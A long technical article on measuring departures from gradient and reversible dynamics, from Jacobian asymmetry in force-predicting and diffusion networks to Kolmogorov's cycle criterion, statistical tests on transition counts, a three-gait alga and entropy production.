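A program computes Jv and Jᵀv through different sequences of operations and rounds every intermediate result, so the two differ slightly even when J is exactly symmetric. For 32-bit numbers, the relative error of each rounding is up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. Finite differences are less accurate, because subtracting two nearly equal outputs and dividing by h magnifies the rounding error. A larger h reduces this error but increases the error from the field's curvature. With the best h and 32-bit numbers, the relative error is about 10⁻⁵.

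Running the same code on a field known to be a gradient gives the measurement's numerical floor. Tan, Aarts and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories*, did this with the derivative of an explicit function and found λ² of about 10⁻¹⁵, so λ was about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The control matters more at low precision. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, has a relative rounding error of up to 0.4%, so a perfect gradient evaluated in that format could show a ratio of around 0.004, as large as some ratios measured in real networks.

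### What the Helmholtz decomposition adds

The ratio measures the rotation in a field but does not identify the function that the rest of the field descends. The Helmholtz decomposition gives a candidate, V, by writing F = −∇V + r, where r has zero divergence, meaning that as much of it flows into any small region as flows out. Taking the divergence of both sides removes r and leaves an equation in which V is the only unknown.

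That equation has many solutions. A harmonic function, such as xy or x² − y², has a gradient with zero divergence, so its gradient can be included in either part. For example, the spiral with w = 2 has velocity (−x − 2y, 2x − y), which can be decomposed using V = (x² + y²)/2 and r = (−2y, 2x), or using V = (x² + y²)/2 − 2xy and r = (−4y, 0). The first potential has its minimum at the origin, where the spiral comes to rest, while the second has a saddle there and falls without limit along the line x = y. Both decompositions are correct and give the same A.

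Glötzl and Richters note that the decomposition is unique under suitable boundary conditions, or if the field decays fast enough at infinity. Trained networks rarely satisfy either condition. *Combining complex Langevin dynamics with score-based and energy-based diffusion models* (2025) points out that network outputs are unreliable far from the training data, which is where the boundary would be. A potential extracted this way therefore depends partly on the tester's choices.

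### Networks that predict atomic forces

Chemists simulate a liquid by computing the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step and repeating. The true forces are minus the gradient of the potential energy. A network can learn the energy and differentiate it to get the forces, which guarantees that the Jacobian of the forces is symmetric. It can instead predict the forces directly, which typically makes it two to three times faster.

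Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, tested the drawbacks of predicting forces directly, mainly on liquid water. They computed λ on a few water structures for four direct-force networks. The value was 0.004 for PET-NC, which they had trained on water, 0.015 and 0.017 for the general-purpose models ORB and Equiformer, and 0.032 for an older design called SOAP-BPNN-NC.

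These totals mostly reflect neighbouring atoms, which interact most strongly. Bigi and colleagues also computed the ratio for the block of the Jacobian that links each pair of atoms. Interaction strength fell quickly with distance, but its antisymmetric part fell more slowly, and the two were comparable at around 6 ångströms. For distant pairs the ratio approached 1, so almost none of the network's long-range interaction came from an energy. They expect this to distort slow, collective motions the most.

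In simulations of water as an isolated system, whose total energy should stay constant, an energy-based network kept the temperature fluctuating around its starting value. With PET-NC the water heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond, and with ORB about ten times faster. PET-NC's rate is less than 0.01 degrees per femtosecond, the usual scale of a simulation step, but it would double the temperature of water at 300 K in about 40 picoseconds. The usual measure of accuracy, average force error, did little to reveal this problem, since PET-NC's was only about 30% higher than that of an energy-based network.

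### How a small asymmetry accumulates

A force field that is not a gradient does net work round some loops, and vibrating atoms go round similar loops again and again. Two unit masses on springs show the effect. Let x and y be their displacements and k the stiffness of both springs, and add a small sideways force with strength a:

x'' = −kx − ay, y'' = −ky + ax.

The Jacobian of this force has λ ≈ a/k. When the point (x, y) circles in the direction of the sideways force, it gains energy on every lap, and its amplitude grows by a factor of about e^(πλ) per oscillation. With λ = 0.004, the amplitude grows by 1.3% per oscillation and doubles after 55 oscillations. If the two springs differ in stiffness by more than 2a, the growth disappears, so λ alone does not determine the rate of heating.

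If the same field set the velocity instead of the acceleration, the point would spiral into the origin, as in the first section. An asymmetry of 0.004 that is harmless in a system that slides to rest can therefore destabilize one without friction.

The water experiments are consistent with this. To find a stable arrangement of atoms, programs move them along the forces until the forces vanish, which is close to moving downhill in energy. PET-NC and ORB could usually do this, although with one common algorithm the remaining forces fluctuated so much that it was hard to decide when to stop. SOAP-BPNN-NC, which had the largest λ, failed badly.

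Adding friction to the simulations only partly helped. A thermostat is an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady. With a weak thermostat acting on each atom, PET-NC's water settled 13 degrees too hot and ORB's 51. A strong one cut the excess to less than half a degree but slowed molecular diffusion about fivefold, cancelling the speed gained by predicting forces directly. A thermostat acting only on the total kinetic energy kept ORB's average temperature within about 1 degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

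Bigi and colleagues recommend networks that predict both energies and direct forces. Their simulations used the direct forces at most steps and corrected them with energy-based forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-based simulation, and the run took only about 20% longer than one with direct forces alone.

They also cite Eissler and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that energy conservation gets worse in larger systems, and Loew and colleagues, who found in 2024 that direct-force networks predict the vibrations of crystals poorly, as expected, because those vibrations depend on the Jacobian of the forces. Bigi and colleagues expect some of the problems to shrink as training sets grow, because the true forces have a potential and a more accurate network will come closer to having one.

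### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A network guides each step by estimating the score, the gradient of log p, where p is the density of the training data blurred by a given amount of noise. The exact score is a gradient by definition, and *Score Shocks* (2026) shows that the equation for how the score changes with the noise level cannot create curl. Any asymmetry in a trained score network is therefore an error of approximation, discretisation or modelling.

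In *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models* (2026), Lam and colleagues measured the asymmetry because their method estimates how much likelier one image is than another by integrating the score along the line between them, which is valid only if the score is a gradient. They tested a pretrained model of CIFAR-10's small photographs at six noise levels, using 16 noisy images per level and two random vectors per image. The antisymmetric share of ‖J‖² was 0.000002% at the highest noise level and peaked at 0.66% near the lowest. They concluded that the score was approximately a gradient.

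Tan and colleagues measured a network that generates field configurations for a model in physics, on a grid of 128 by 128 sites. The full Jacobian would have 268 million entries, so they used one forward and one reverse product per random vector. The antisymmetric share was about one half before training and about 10⁻⁵ late in training. It was largest at the lowest noise level, where their loss gives the score the least weight. Taking square roots puts these results on the same scale as those for forces:

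| Field | Asymmetry ratio λ | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient (numerical floor) | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | Tan and colleagues |
| Physics score network, late in training | about 0.003 | Tan and colleagues |
| Four direct-force networks, on water | 0.004 to 0.032 | Bigi and colleagues |
| Image score network, across noise levels | 0.0001 to 0.08 | *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models* |
| Untrained network | about 0.71 | Tan and colleagues |

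At low noise the image model is more asymmetric than any of the force networks, yet its samples are good. This is partly because some rotations leave the distribution of samples unchanged. For a density p, one can choose the decomposition so that p·r has zero divergence, rather than the remainder r itself. The remainder then moves probability around without changing the density anywhere, as the noisy spiral's rotation does on its round hump. Horvat and Pfister, whose work *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (2026) reviews, found that exact sampling depends only on the gradient part of the score.

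The symmetric and antisymmetric parts of a velocity field's Jacobian J affect numerical error differently. If δ is the gap between two nearby trajectories, the squared gap changes at the rate 2δᵀJδ. The antisymmetric part A contributes nothing to this rate, because δᵀAδ is always zero. *On the Role of Strain and Vorticity in Numerical Integration Error* (Tao and Choi, 2026) proves that the symmetric part can amplify integration errors exponentially, while the antisymmetric part adds to the error of each step only linearly. This limit doesn't apply to the atoms in a simulation, because forces set their accelerations rather than their velocities, and two simulations can also differ in the atoms' velocities.

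The practical evidence is mixed. Chao and colleagues reported that asymmetry can degrade samples and proposed a training penalty to reduce it. Salimans and Ho found that forcing the network to be a gradient reduces sample quality little, if at all, which suggests that the model doesn't benefit much from being able to represent rotation.

Asymmetry is a more serious problem for anyone who wants the density. In *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?* (2025), Vuong and colleagues integrated trained scores around closed paths, built in three ways, within regions where the data are dense. The integrals were not zero, so the difference in log-probability between two images computed from such a score depends on the path of integration.

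*Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (Aarts, Habibi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. Half the squared length of the network's output vector serves as an energy, and the score is minus the gradient of that energy. Training takes more computation, but the energy gives the density directly, up to a constant factor. *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers* (Roy, Hauberg and Krämer, 2025) instead treats the gradient condition as a constraint during training, adjusting each weight update to move towards satisfying it.

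### When the correct field is not a gradient

Flow matching is a related way to train generators. Each training example joins a starting point from a source distribution, such as random noise, to an end point from the data with a straight line. The network learns to predict the velocity along these lines, and where many lines cross, the best prediction is their average velocity.

*Potential Flow, Stress, and Straightness in Flow Matching* (Liu, Olszewski and Xu, 2026) works out when this average is a gradient, assuming that the program draws the two points independently. If the source is Gaussian, the off-diagonal part of the velocity's Jacobian is proportional to that of S₀H, where S₀ is the source's covariance matrix and H is the symmetric matrix of second derivatives of the log-density at that moment. When the source is equally wide in every direction, S₀ is a multiple of the identity,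 so the Jacobian is symmetric. If the source's variance is four times as large along y as along x, the Jacobian's lower-left entry is four times its upper-right one, and the field rotates wherever those entries aren't zero. The paper also proves that, in two or more dimensions, the only sources with a smooth, everywhere positive density that give a gradient for every two-point target are Gaussians that are equally wide in every direction.

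They then compared ordinary networks with networks built to output a gradient, on two-dimensional examples. With the equally wide Gaussian source, the gradient constraint cut the velocity error by about 15%. The exact field rotates with an unequal Gaussian and with a mixture of Gaussians, and in those two cases the constraint raised the error six- to sevenfold. The constrained networks have λ = 0 in all three cases because their design guarantees it, whether or not the target field has a potential.

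## Testing transitions between discrete states with Kolmogorov's cycle criterion

Many systems jump between discrete states, as when an ion channel opens and closes or a swimming cell switches gaits. These systems have no velocity or Jacobian, but we can compute an exact counterpart of circulation around a loop from their jump probabilities.

Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that a Markov chain in state i moves next to state j, and πᵢ the fraction of time it spends in state i in the steady state. Detailed balance requires πᵢpᵢⱼ = πⱼpⱼᵢ for every pair of states, so checking it directly means working out the steady state first. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov found a test that needs only the transition probabilities. A chain that can get from any state to any other satisfies detailed balance if and only if, for every cycle of distinct states, the product of the probabilities in one direction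 equals the product in the other. With three states there is one cycle, and the condition is

p₁₂p₂₃p₃₁ = p₁₃p₃₂p₂₁.

For a chain in continuous time, transition rates take the place of probabilities. The cycle affinity is the logarithm of the ratio of the two products. For the first section's ring, with rates of 2 clockwise and 1 anticlockwise, the products are 8 and 1, so the affinity is log 8, or 2.08. From any state on the ring, the chain is therefore eight times as likely to complete the loop clockwise without reversing as it is to do so anticlockwise.

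### Heights on a graph

The criterion is a case of a general fact about graphs. Each state is a node, and an edge joins two nodes if the chain can move between them. Each edge has a number for crossing it in one direction and the negative of that number for crossing it in the other. These numbers are differences between heights assigned to the nodes if and only if they sum to zero around every cycle.

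If the heights exist, the numbers around any cycle sum to zero because the walker returns to the starting height. Conversely, if the numbers around every cycle sum to zero, we can set one node's height to 0 and find any other node's height by adding the numbers along a path to it. Any two paths to a node give the same height, because going out along one and back along the other forms a loop, which sums to zero. This is the discrete version of the method described earlier for rebuilding a potential from line integrals. A symmetric Jacobian does not guarantee a potential in a region with a hole, but the condition here does guarantee one because it covers every cycle, including those around holes.

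For Kolmogorov's criterion, the number on the edge from i to j is log(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ), and its sum round a cycle is the cycle affinity. If every affinity is zero, there is a height V for each state such that

Vᵢ − Vⱼ = log(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ).

Let wᵢ = e^(−Vᵢ). The equation becomes wᵢpᵢⱼ = wⱼpⱼᵢ, which is detailed balance for the weights w. Summing both sides over i gives wⱼ on the right, because the probabilities of moving from state j to each state, including j itself, add up to 1. A step of the chain therefore leaves the weights unchanged, so dividing them by their total gives the steady state π, and V is −log π plus a constant. Conversely, if detailed balance holds, multiplying its equations around a cycle gives the criterion, because each π appears once on each side and cancels. Kelly (1979), in *Reversibility and Stochastic Networks*, gives the standard account.

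A reversible chain with potential V can move uphill, but each downhill move from state i to state j is e^(Vᵢ − Vⱼ) times as likely as the reverse move.

Jiang, Hlynka and colleagues (2018), in *Reversibility Checking for Markov Chains*, give an example with four states, in which states 1 and 2 never exchange directly and neither do 3 and 4:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
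| 1 | 0.425 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |

The only cycle is 1→3→2→4→1. Its product is 0.075 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001875, and the reverse product, 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.3, is the same, so the chain satisfies Kolmogorov's criterion. Setting w₁ = 1 gives w₃ = 0.075/0.3 = 0.25, w₂ = 0.25 and w₄ = 0.25 × 0.2/0.05 = 1. The steady state is therefore (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4), and states 2 and 3 are higher in potential than the other two by log 4, or 1.39. Jiang and colleagues print 3/8 and 1/8 in place of 0.4 and 0.1, but those values do not balance, because the flow from 1 to 3 would be 0.028 per step and the flow back 0.0375.

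### Potential games

In 1996 the economists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley applied the same fact to games. Each node is a combination of strategies, one per player, and each edge is a change of strategy by a single player, labeled with the resulting change in that player's payoff. If the numbers sum to zero round every cycle, the game has a potential, which changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever player moves. Monderer and Shapley proved that it is enough to check cycles of four moves, in which two players each change strategy and then change back. A cycle in which only one player moves always sums to zero.

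In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Starting from mutual cooperation, player 1 defects and gains 2, player 2 defects and gains 1, player 1 returns to cooperation and loses 1, and player 2 returns to cooperation and loses 2. These changes sum to zero, so the game has a potential, which is 0 at mutual cooperation, 2 when only one player defects, and 3 at mutual defection.

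In matching pennies, player 1 wins a penny from player 2 if their coins show the same face and loses one if they differ. The loser can gain two pennies by turning their coin over. After four such turns the coins are back where they started and the gains add up to eight pennies, so the game has no potential function.

Players in the prisoner's dilemma who follow their own interests act as if they were maximizing a single function, though neither has that goal. The function is highest at mutual defection, which gives both of them less than mutual cooperation. A system can therefore pass a potential test even if no one agent or purpose directs it.

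### How many cycles to check

If every pair of states is connected, four states have 7 cycles and five have 37. Jiang and colleagues count 556,014 for ten. Most of these cycles don't need a separate check, because affinities add. When two cycles share an edge and cross it in opposite directions, that edge's contributions cancel, so the two affinities sum to the affinity of the larger cycle formed by the remaining edges.

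The efficient procedure starts with a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all N states without forming a loop. The tree has N − 1 edges, and following them from one state gives every state a provisional potential. Each remaining edge closes exactly one cycle with the tree, so a graph with E edges needs only E − N + 1 checks. Ten fully connected states need 45 − 10 + 1 = 36 checks.

When every pair of states is connected, it is enough to check Kolmogorov's criterion on triangles. Cruz de la Rosa and Guerrero-Poblete (2026), in *Reducing Kolmogorov's Reversibility Criterion Via a Basis for the Interaction Graph Kernel*, identify a sufficient set of (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 triangles for N states. For four states, the set is 1-2-3, 1-2-4 and 2-3-4. The affinity of the remaining triangle, 1-3-4, is that of 1-2-4 plus that of 2-3-4 minus that of 1-2-3. Kelly observed that triangles also suffice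 if there is one state that every other state can reach in a single step.

Jiang and colleagues turn the tree procedure into operations on the table of probabilities. The tester multiplies one row after another by a constant until the two entries for each tree edge are equal. The chain is reversible exactly when the resulting table is symmetric. Multiplying a row doesn't affect the criterion, because a cycle through that row's state uses one entry from the row in each direction, so both products change by the same factor. For the same reason, a tester can use either transition rates or the probabilities of each next jump and get the same affinity.

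If the graph is a tree, it has no cycles and the chain always passes. Virtamo's *Time reversal* proves this by cutting one edge, which splits the states into two groups. In the steady state, equal probability must flow each way between the groups, and that edge is the only route, so the flows along it balance. The graph is a tree for every two-state chain and for any chain that moves only one step up or down a line, like the length of a queue that people join and leave one at a time. The tester learns nothing about the mechanism from a pass in these cases.

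A chain can be irreversible even if its population settles without oscillating, so the absence of oscillation can't replace Kolmogorov's criterion. Shuttleworth, Preston and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative deterministic Markov models in mathematical biology*, show that the rate matrix of a reversible chain has only real eigenvalues, which rules out oscillation. But one of their three-state examples is irreversible and also has only real eigenvalues. Its rates are 1, 3 and 5 clockwise and 2, 4 and 10 anticlockwise, so the products are 15 and 80, and the affinity is 1.67 in the anticlockwise direction. Its nonzero eigenvalues are −17.1 and −7.9.

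### Estimating the affinity from counts

A tester with a record of a system has to estimate the probabilities. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of recorded moves from i to j. The estimate of pᵢⱼ is nᵢⱼ divided by the number of steps that start in i. These totals cancel round a cycle, so the estimated affinity is

A = Σ log(nᵢⱼ/nⱼᵢ),

summed over the edges of the cycle in one direction. Its variance is approximately

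Σ (1/nᵢⱼ + 1/nⱼᵢ),

because the logarithm of a count n has a variance of about 1/n. Moves out of the same state compete with each other, which makes their counts correlated, but those correlations cancel because the cycle leaves each state once in each direction.

Suppose a record of a three-state loop contains 120 clockwise moves and 80 anticlockwise moves on each edge. The affinity is 3 × log(120/80) = 1.216. The variance is 3 × (1/120 + 1/80) = 0.0625, so the standard error is 0.25. The estimate is almost five standard errors from zero, and the 95% interval runs from 0.73 to 1.71. Over that interval, the system is between 2 and 5.5 times as likely to complete the loop clockwise without reversing as it is to do so anticlockwise.

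If each of the 600 moves were equally likely to go either way, the net displacement would have a standard deviation of √600, or about 24.5 moves (8 laps). The observed net displacement is 120 moves (40 laps), about five standard deviations from zero.

Checking several independent cycles separately leads to false alarms. With 36 triangles and the usual 5% threshold, a reversible chain would fail about two on average. To avoid this, one can sum (nᵢⱼ − nⱼᵢ)²/(nᵢⱼ + nⱼᵢ) over the edges for one long record in the steady state, and compare the total with a chi-squared distribution that has E − N + 1 degrees of freedom, one per independent cycle. In the example, the total is 3 × 40²/200 = 24, with one degree of freedom rather than three because the net flow in a single record has to be the same on all three edges, to within one move. Steuber's *Inference in Reversible Markov Chains* (2011) and a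 paper by Steuber, Kiessler and Lund develop two chi-squared tests that also use the differences between paired counts.

Some estimation methods assume reversibility, so they cannot be used to test for it. Steuber discusses one that replaces nᵢⱼ with the average of nᵢⱼ and nⱼᵢ. If the chain is reversible, this can halve the variance of the estimated probabilities. In the example, it changes both 120 and 80 to 100, which removes the circulation.

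### An alga with three gaits

*Pyramimonas octopus* is a single-celled marine alga that swims with eight flagella. Wan and Goldstein (2018), in *Time Irreversibility and Criticality in the Motility of a Flagellate Microorganism*, filmed it and found three gaits. In a run, which lasts about a second, the cell swims forwards. In a stop, which lasts several seconds, its body stays still while the flagella quiver. In a shock, which lasts about a twentieth of a second, the flagella swing in front of the cell and it shoots backwards. A cycle needs at least three gaits, so the bacterium *E. coli*, which alternates between running and tumbling, would pass a test on its gaits regardless of what drove the switching.

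Wan and Goldstein classified the gaits by swimming speed and fitted a Markov chain to 1,377 transitions by 233 cells. The fitted rates, per second, are:

| From | To stop | To run | To shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 0.008 | 0.124 |
| Run | 0.281 | – | 1.049 |
| Shock | 0 | 19.77 | – |

The steady state of this chain is 66.7% stop, 31.3% run and 2.1% shock. The flow from stop to shock is 0.667 × 0.124 = 0.083 per second, and there is no direct flow back. The net flows from shock to run and from run to stop are also 0.083, up to rounding. The average cell therefore completes one net cycle from stop to shock to run and back to stop about every 12 seconds.

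Wan and Goldstein applied Kolmogorov's criterion to the probabilities of each next jump. Around the cycle stop→shock→run→stop, the product is 0.9418 × 1.0000 × 0.2112 = 0.199. They print 0.187, which doesn't match their own probabilities, but the criterion fails with either value because the product in the other direction is 0.0582 × 0.7888 × 0 = 0.

If the other probabilities were right, Kolmogorov's criterion would require 81% of shocks to end in a stop. The published standard error of the average shock duration, 0.05 ± 0.002 seconds, implies that the cells left the shock gait about 625 times. If the dynamics were reversible, about 500 of those exits would have gone directly to a stop, but Wan and Goldstein observed none.

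The definition of the gaits may explain part of this. Run speeds lie between stop speeds and shock speeds, so a cell that slowed from a shock to a stop would pass through the run range, and the software could record a short run. A cell leaving a stop accelerates within milliseconds and can skip that range. Even so, starting suddenly and stopping gradually is a real asymmetry in time.

### Transitions missing from the record

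If a formula gives a move positive probability and its reverse zero probability, the chain is irreversible. Every state has positive steady-state probability, so the flows between the two states can't balance. A zero count is weaker evidence, since the move may be rare. *The importance of thermodynamics for molecular systems* argues that any molecular reaction that can happen can also run in reverse, although models that treat some reactions as one-way often work well. Taken literally, the alga's counts give an infinite affinity, but a longer record might contain the missing move and make it finite.

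There are several ways to estimate the rate of a transition that was never observed. Wan and Goldstein used 1/(πT), where π is the steady-state share of the starting gait and T is the length of their longest track, 78.17 seconds. For shock to stop this gives 0.6 per second, or 3.1% of all exits from shock. That is too high, because the record would then contain about 19 such moves instead of none. Another option is to use an upper limit, since an event that never occurs in n trials has a probability below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A third is to treat the zero as half a count.

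| Treatment of the missing move | Share of shocks ending in a stop | Cycle affinity |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and Goldstein's substitute | 3.1% | 4.9 |
| 95% upper limit, 3/625 | 0.48% | 6.8 |
| Half a count | 0.08% | 8.6 |

The alga fails the test under all three, but the size of the affinity depends mostly on the tester's choice. This matters for entropy production, which grows with the affinity.

When many counts are small, the normal approximation behind the standard error and the chi-squared test becomes inaccurate. *Exact goodness-of-fit tests for Markov chains* (2013) replaces it with simulation. *Bayesian analysis for reversible Markov chains* shows that the number of times a record crosses each edge, counting both directions together, contains all the record's information about the probabilities of a reversible chain. The tester can therefore generate many random records with the same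 two-way totals and count how often their circulation is at least as large as the observed one. The Bayesian approach instead compares how well a reversible chain and an unrestricted chain predict the record.

### Steady state and memory

Comparing nᵢⱼ with nⱼᵢ is valid only for a system in its steady state. The cycle affinity can also be used before then, because Kolmogorov's criterion concerns the transition probabilities, which stay the same while the chain settles. Suppose 3,000 walkers start in state A of a three-state chain, and each has a probability of 0.1 per step of moving to each of the other two states. This chain is symmetric and therefore reversible. After two steps, the expected counts are 540 from A to B and 30 back, 540 from A to C and 30 back, and 30 each way between B and C. Two of the three pairs are far from balanced, but the affinity is log(540/30) + log(30/30) + log(30/540)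 = 0.

In *Inferring cell state by quantitative motility analysis reveals a dynamic state system*, Kimmel, Chang and colleagues (2018) sorted mouse cells into states by how they moved, using 79 features of each cell's path, and tracked the switches between states. The switching in fibroblasts and myoblasts (muscle precursor cells) was consistent with detailed balance. Muscle stem cells had net flows between states, and Kimmel and colleagues concluded that an external force must drive the switching. But these stem cells were activating and becoming more like myoblasts. A population on its way to a new steady state has net flows even if its dynamics descend a fixed potential, so the flows alone don't rule out a potential.

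The transition probabilities must also stay constant over the record. A tester can check this by splitting the record in half and comparing the estimates from each half. Steuber credits Theodore Anderson and Leo Goodman with formal tests, published in 1957, of whether the probabilities are constant and how many past states the next move depends on.

If the next move depends on more than the present state, counts of single moves can fail to reveal the direction of time. A record that repeats AABABB forever moves from A to B as often as from B to A, as any long two-state record must. Played backwards, it repeats AABBAB instead. The shortest strings that reveal the difference have four letters. AABA occurs in every repeat, but its reverse, ABAA, never occurs. Memory of this kind can arise when a tester gives several states the same label, which merges them. Wolfer and Watanabe (2023) point out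 in *A Geometric Reduction Approach for Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* that merging the states of a Markov chain can break the Markov property.

BK channels, which let potassium out of cells, have only two visible levels, open and closed, so their transition counts always balance. Studies of ion channels like these look at durations instead. *Single-channel kinetics of BK (Slo1) channels* describes recordings with hundreds of thousands of openings and closings. Song and Magleby analysed the durations in such records forwards and backwards and found no difference, so modellers of these channels choose rates whose products agree in both directions round every loop of hidden states.

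Recording too infrequently also hides circulation. If we observe the ring with rates of 2 and 1 once every half unit of time, the affinity estimated from its apparent moves falls from 2.08 to 0.51. At one observation per unit of time, it falls to 0.09, because the chain moves three times between observations on average and its successive observed states are nearly independent.

### How much data the test needs

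When n moves are spread evenly over a cycle of L edges, the standard error of the affinity is about 2L/√n. Detecting an affinity A with 80% power at the 5% level takes roughly 31L²/A² moves. A three-state loop needs about 190 moves if its affinity is 1.2 and about 28,000 if it is 0.1.

Passing the test on a short record is weak evidence of reversibility. If the three-state example had 104 moves one way and 96 the other on each edge, the affinity would be 0.24 with a standard error of 0.24. That is consistent with a reversible chain, but also with one that is twice as likely to go round clockwise as anticlockwise. It's better to report a confidence interval for the affinity than whether the chain passed.

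Transitions in real records are rarely spread evenly, and the rarest transition on a cycle limits the precision, because a count of n makes the standard error at least 1/√n. The alga's 1,377 transitions include only about six from stop to run, so the standard error is at least about 0.4, and recording more shocks and runs would barely reduce it.

Theoretical work on a related problem also finds that rare states increase the amount of data needed. Fried and Wolfer (2021), in *Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains*, give a method for telling whether an unknown chain is the same as a known one or differs from it by at least ε, measured by how distinguishable their records are. The method needs a number of steps proportional to 1/(π*ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors, where π* is the steady-state share of the rarest state. It assumes that both chains are reversible, so it can't test reversibility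 itself.

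## Entropy production as a measure of distance from reversible dynamics

A cycle affinity measures the bias of one loop but not how often the system goes round it, and a Markov chain with ten fully connected states has 36 independent loops. Entropy production combines the affinities and flows into one number that is zero exactly when the steady state is reversible. It is also defined for noisy systems that move continuously and so have no discrete cycles to check.

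### Evidence about the direction of time

Imagine a film of a system in its steady state, and a viewer who knows the system's statistics but not which way the film is running. For any path in the film, the viewer can divide its probability in a forward film by its probability in a reversed one. The logarithm of this ratio measures how strongly the path favours the forward direction. Entropy production is the average of this logarithm over films that do run forwards, divided by the length T of the film:

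e = (1/T) Σ P(path) log [P(path) / P(reversed path)].

The entropy production rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between forward and reversed paths, divided by the path duration T. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and each nat of evidence multiplies the odds that a path is running forward rather than backward by 2.72. Da Costa and Pavliotis (2022), in *The entropy production of stationary diffusions*, explain that for a Markov process in its steady state the rate is the same for every T. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every path is as probable as its reverse.

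### From flows and affinities to one number

In a Markov chain, the probability of a path is the steady-state probability of its first state times the transition probabilities along the way. Dividing by the probability of the reversed path gives one factor pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ for each step from i to j, and one factor for the two end states. The end states have the same distribution in the steady state, so the logarithm of their factor averages to zero. A step from i to j makes up a share πᵢpᵢⱼ of all steps, which leaves

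e = Σ Jᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ), where Jᵢⱼ = πᵢpᵢⱼ − πⱼpⱼᵢ

and the sum counts each pair of states once. J is the net flow, or probability current, from i to j. With transition rates in place of probabilities, the same formula gives entropy production per unit of time.

In 1976 the physicist Jürgen Schnakenberg rewrote this sum in terms of cycles. His method starts from the spanning tree of the previous section, which gives every state a height V such that log(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ) = Vᵢ − Vⱼ on each edge of the tree. An edge outside the tree, called a chord, closes one cycle. Its logarithm is Vᵢ − Vⱼ + A, where A is the affinity of that cycle in the direction from i to j. When we put these into the sum, each height ends up multiplied by the total net flow out of its state, which is zero in the steady state. Only the chords remain:

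e = Σ (net flow along the chord) × (affinity of the cycle it closes).

The three-state record with 120 clockwise and 80 anticlockwise moves on each edge has one chord. The net flow along it is 40 out of 600 moves, or 0.067 per transition, and the affinity is 1.216. Their product, the entropy production, is 0.081 nats per transition. An observer who knew the transition probabilities would need about 37 transitions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 on whether the record was running forward or backward.

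A chain with two independent cycles shows how much freedom the method leaves. Its transition rates are:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | – | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | – |

Each row has the same total as the matching column, so the chain spends a quarter of its time in each state. The net flow is 0.5 from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and 0.25 from 3 to 4, from 4 to 1 and from 3 to 1. If the tree consists of the edges 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, the chords are 1→2 and 4→1. They close the cycles 1→2→3→1, with affinity log 18, and 4→1→3→4, with affinity log 2. The entropy production rate is therefore 0.5 × 2.890 + 0.25 × 0.693 = 1.62 nats per unit of time.

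If we use the edge 1–2 in the tree instead of 1–3, the chords become 3→1 and 4→1, with affinities log 18 and log 36. The total, 0.25 × 2.890 + 0.25 × 3.584, is still 1.62. Biddle (2026), in *A method for calculating entropy production without knowing transition rates*, notes that the formula holds for any choice of tree. But the contribution of 1→2→3→1 falls from 1.45 to 0.72, so Schnakenberg's terms do not measure how much of the irreversibility comes from a particular loop.

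### The alga's missing transition

The alga's three gaits form a single cycle, so its entropy production is the product of one flow, 0.083 per second, and one affinity. The affinity depends on the rate assumed for the transition from shock to stop, which was not observed.

Wan and Goldstein's substitute for that rate, 1/(πT), amounts to assuming that the move happens on average once in a period T. They set T to the length of their longest track, but the choice matters a great deal:

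| Assumed period T | Rate of the unseen move, per second | Cycle affinity | Entropy production, nats per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest single track, 78 s | 0.6 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Time needed for 1,377 transitions at the fitted rates, about 1,500 s | 0.03 | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| Total recording time, of the order of 10,000 s | 0.005 | 9.7 | 0.8 |

The middle row is included because the fitted rates don't match the reported recording time of 10,000 seconds. At those rates the cells switch gait 0.92 times per second, so 1,377 transitions should take about 1,500 seconds. Some of the extra time may come from tracks that the fit left out.

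Each tenfold cut in the assumed rate adds 0.19 nats per second to the estimated entropy production, without limit, so the record gives no upper bound. The previous section's 95% limit on the share of shocks that end in a stop gives a rough lower bound of about 0.55 nats per second, if we treat the other rates as exact. The 0.4 in the first row is therefore probably too low.

The entropy production of 0.249 that Wan and Goldstein report does not belong in the table because it is neither a rate per second nor an amount per jump. They filled in the missing move as in the first row, but they multiplied the share of time spent in each gait by the probabilities of each next jump instead of by the transition rates. In a steady state, the net flow from stop to shock should equal the net flow from run to stop, but their calculation gives 0.615 and 0.027. They also entered the missing rate, 0.6 per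 second, as a probability, although the other probability of leaving a shock was already 1. Applying their method to their published rounded values gives about 0.24. The result is still positive, and their conclusion that the gait-switching is irreversible stands.

### Systems that move continuously

Now let the state x vary continuously, with drift a(x) and diffusion matrix D, so that over a short time dt the system takes a random step with mean a dt and covariance 2D dt. In the steady state, with density p, the probability current is

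J = ap − D∇p.

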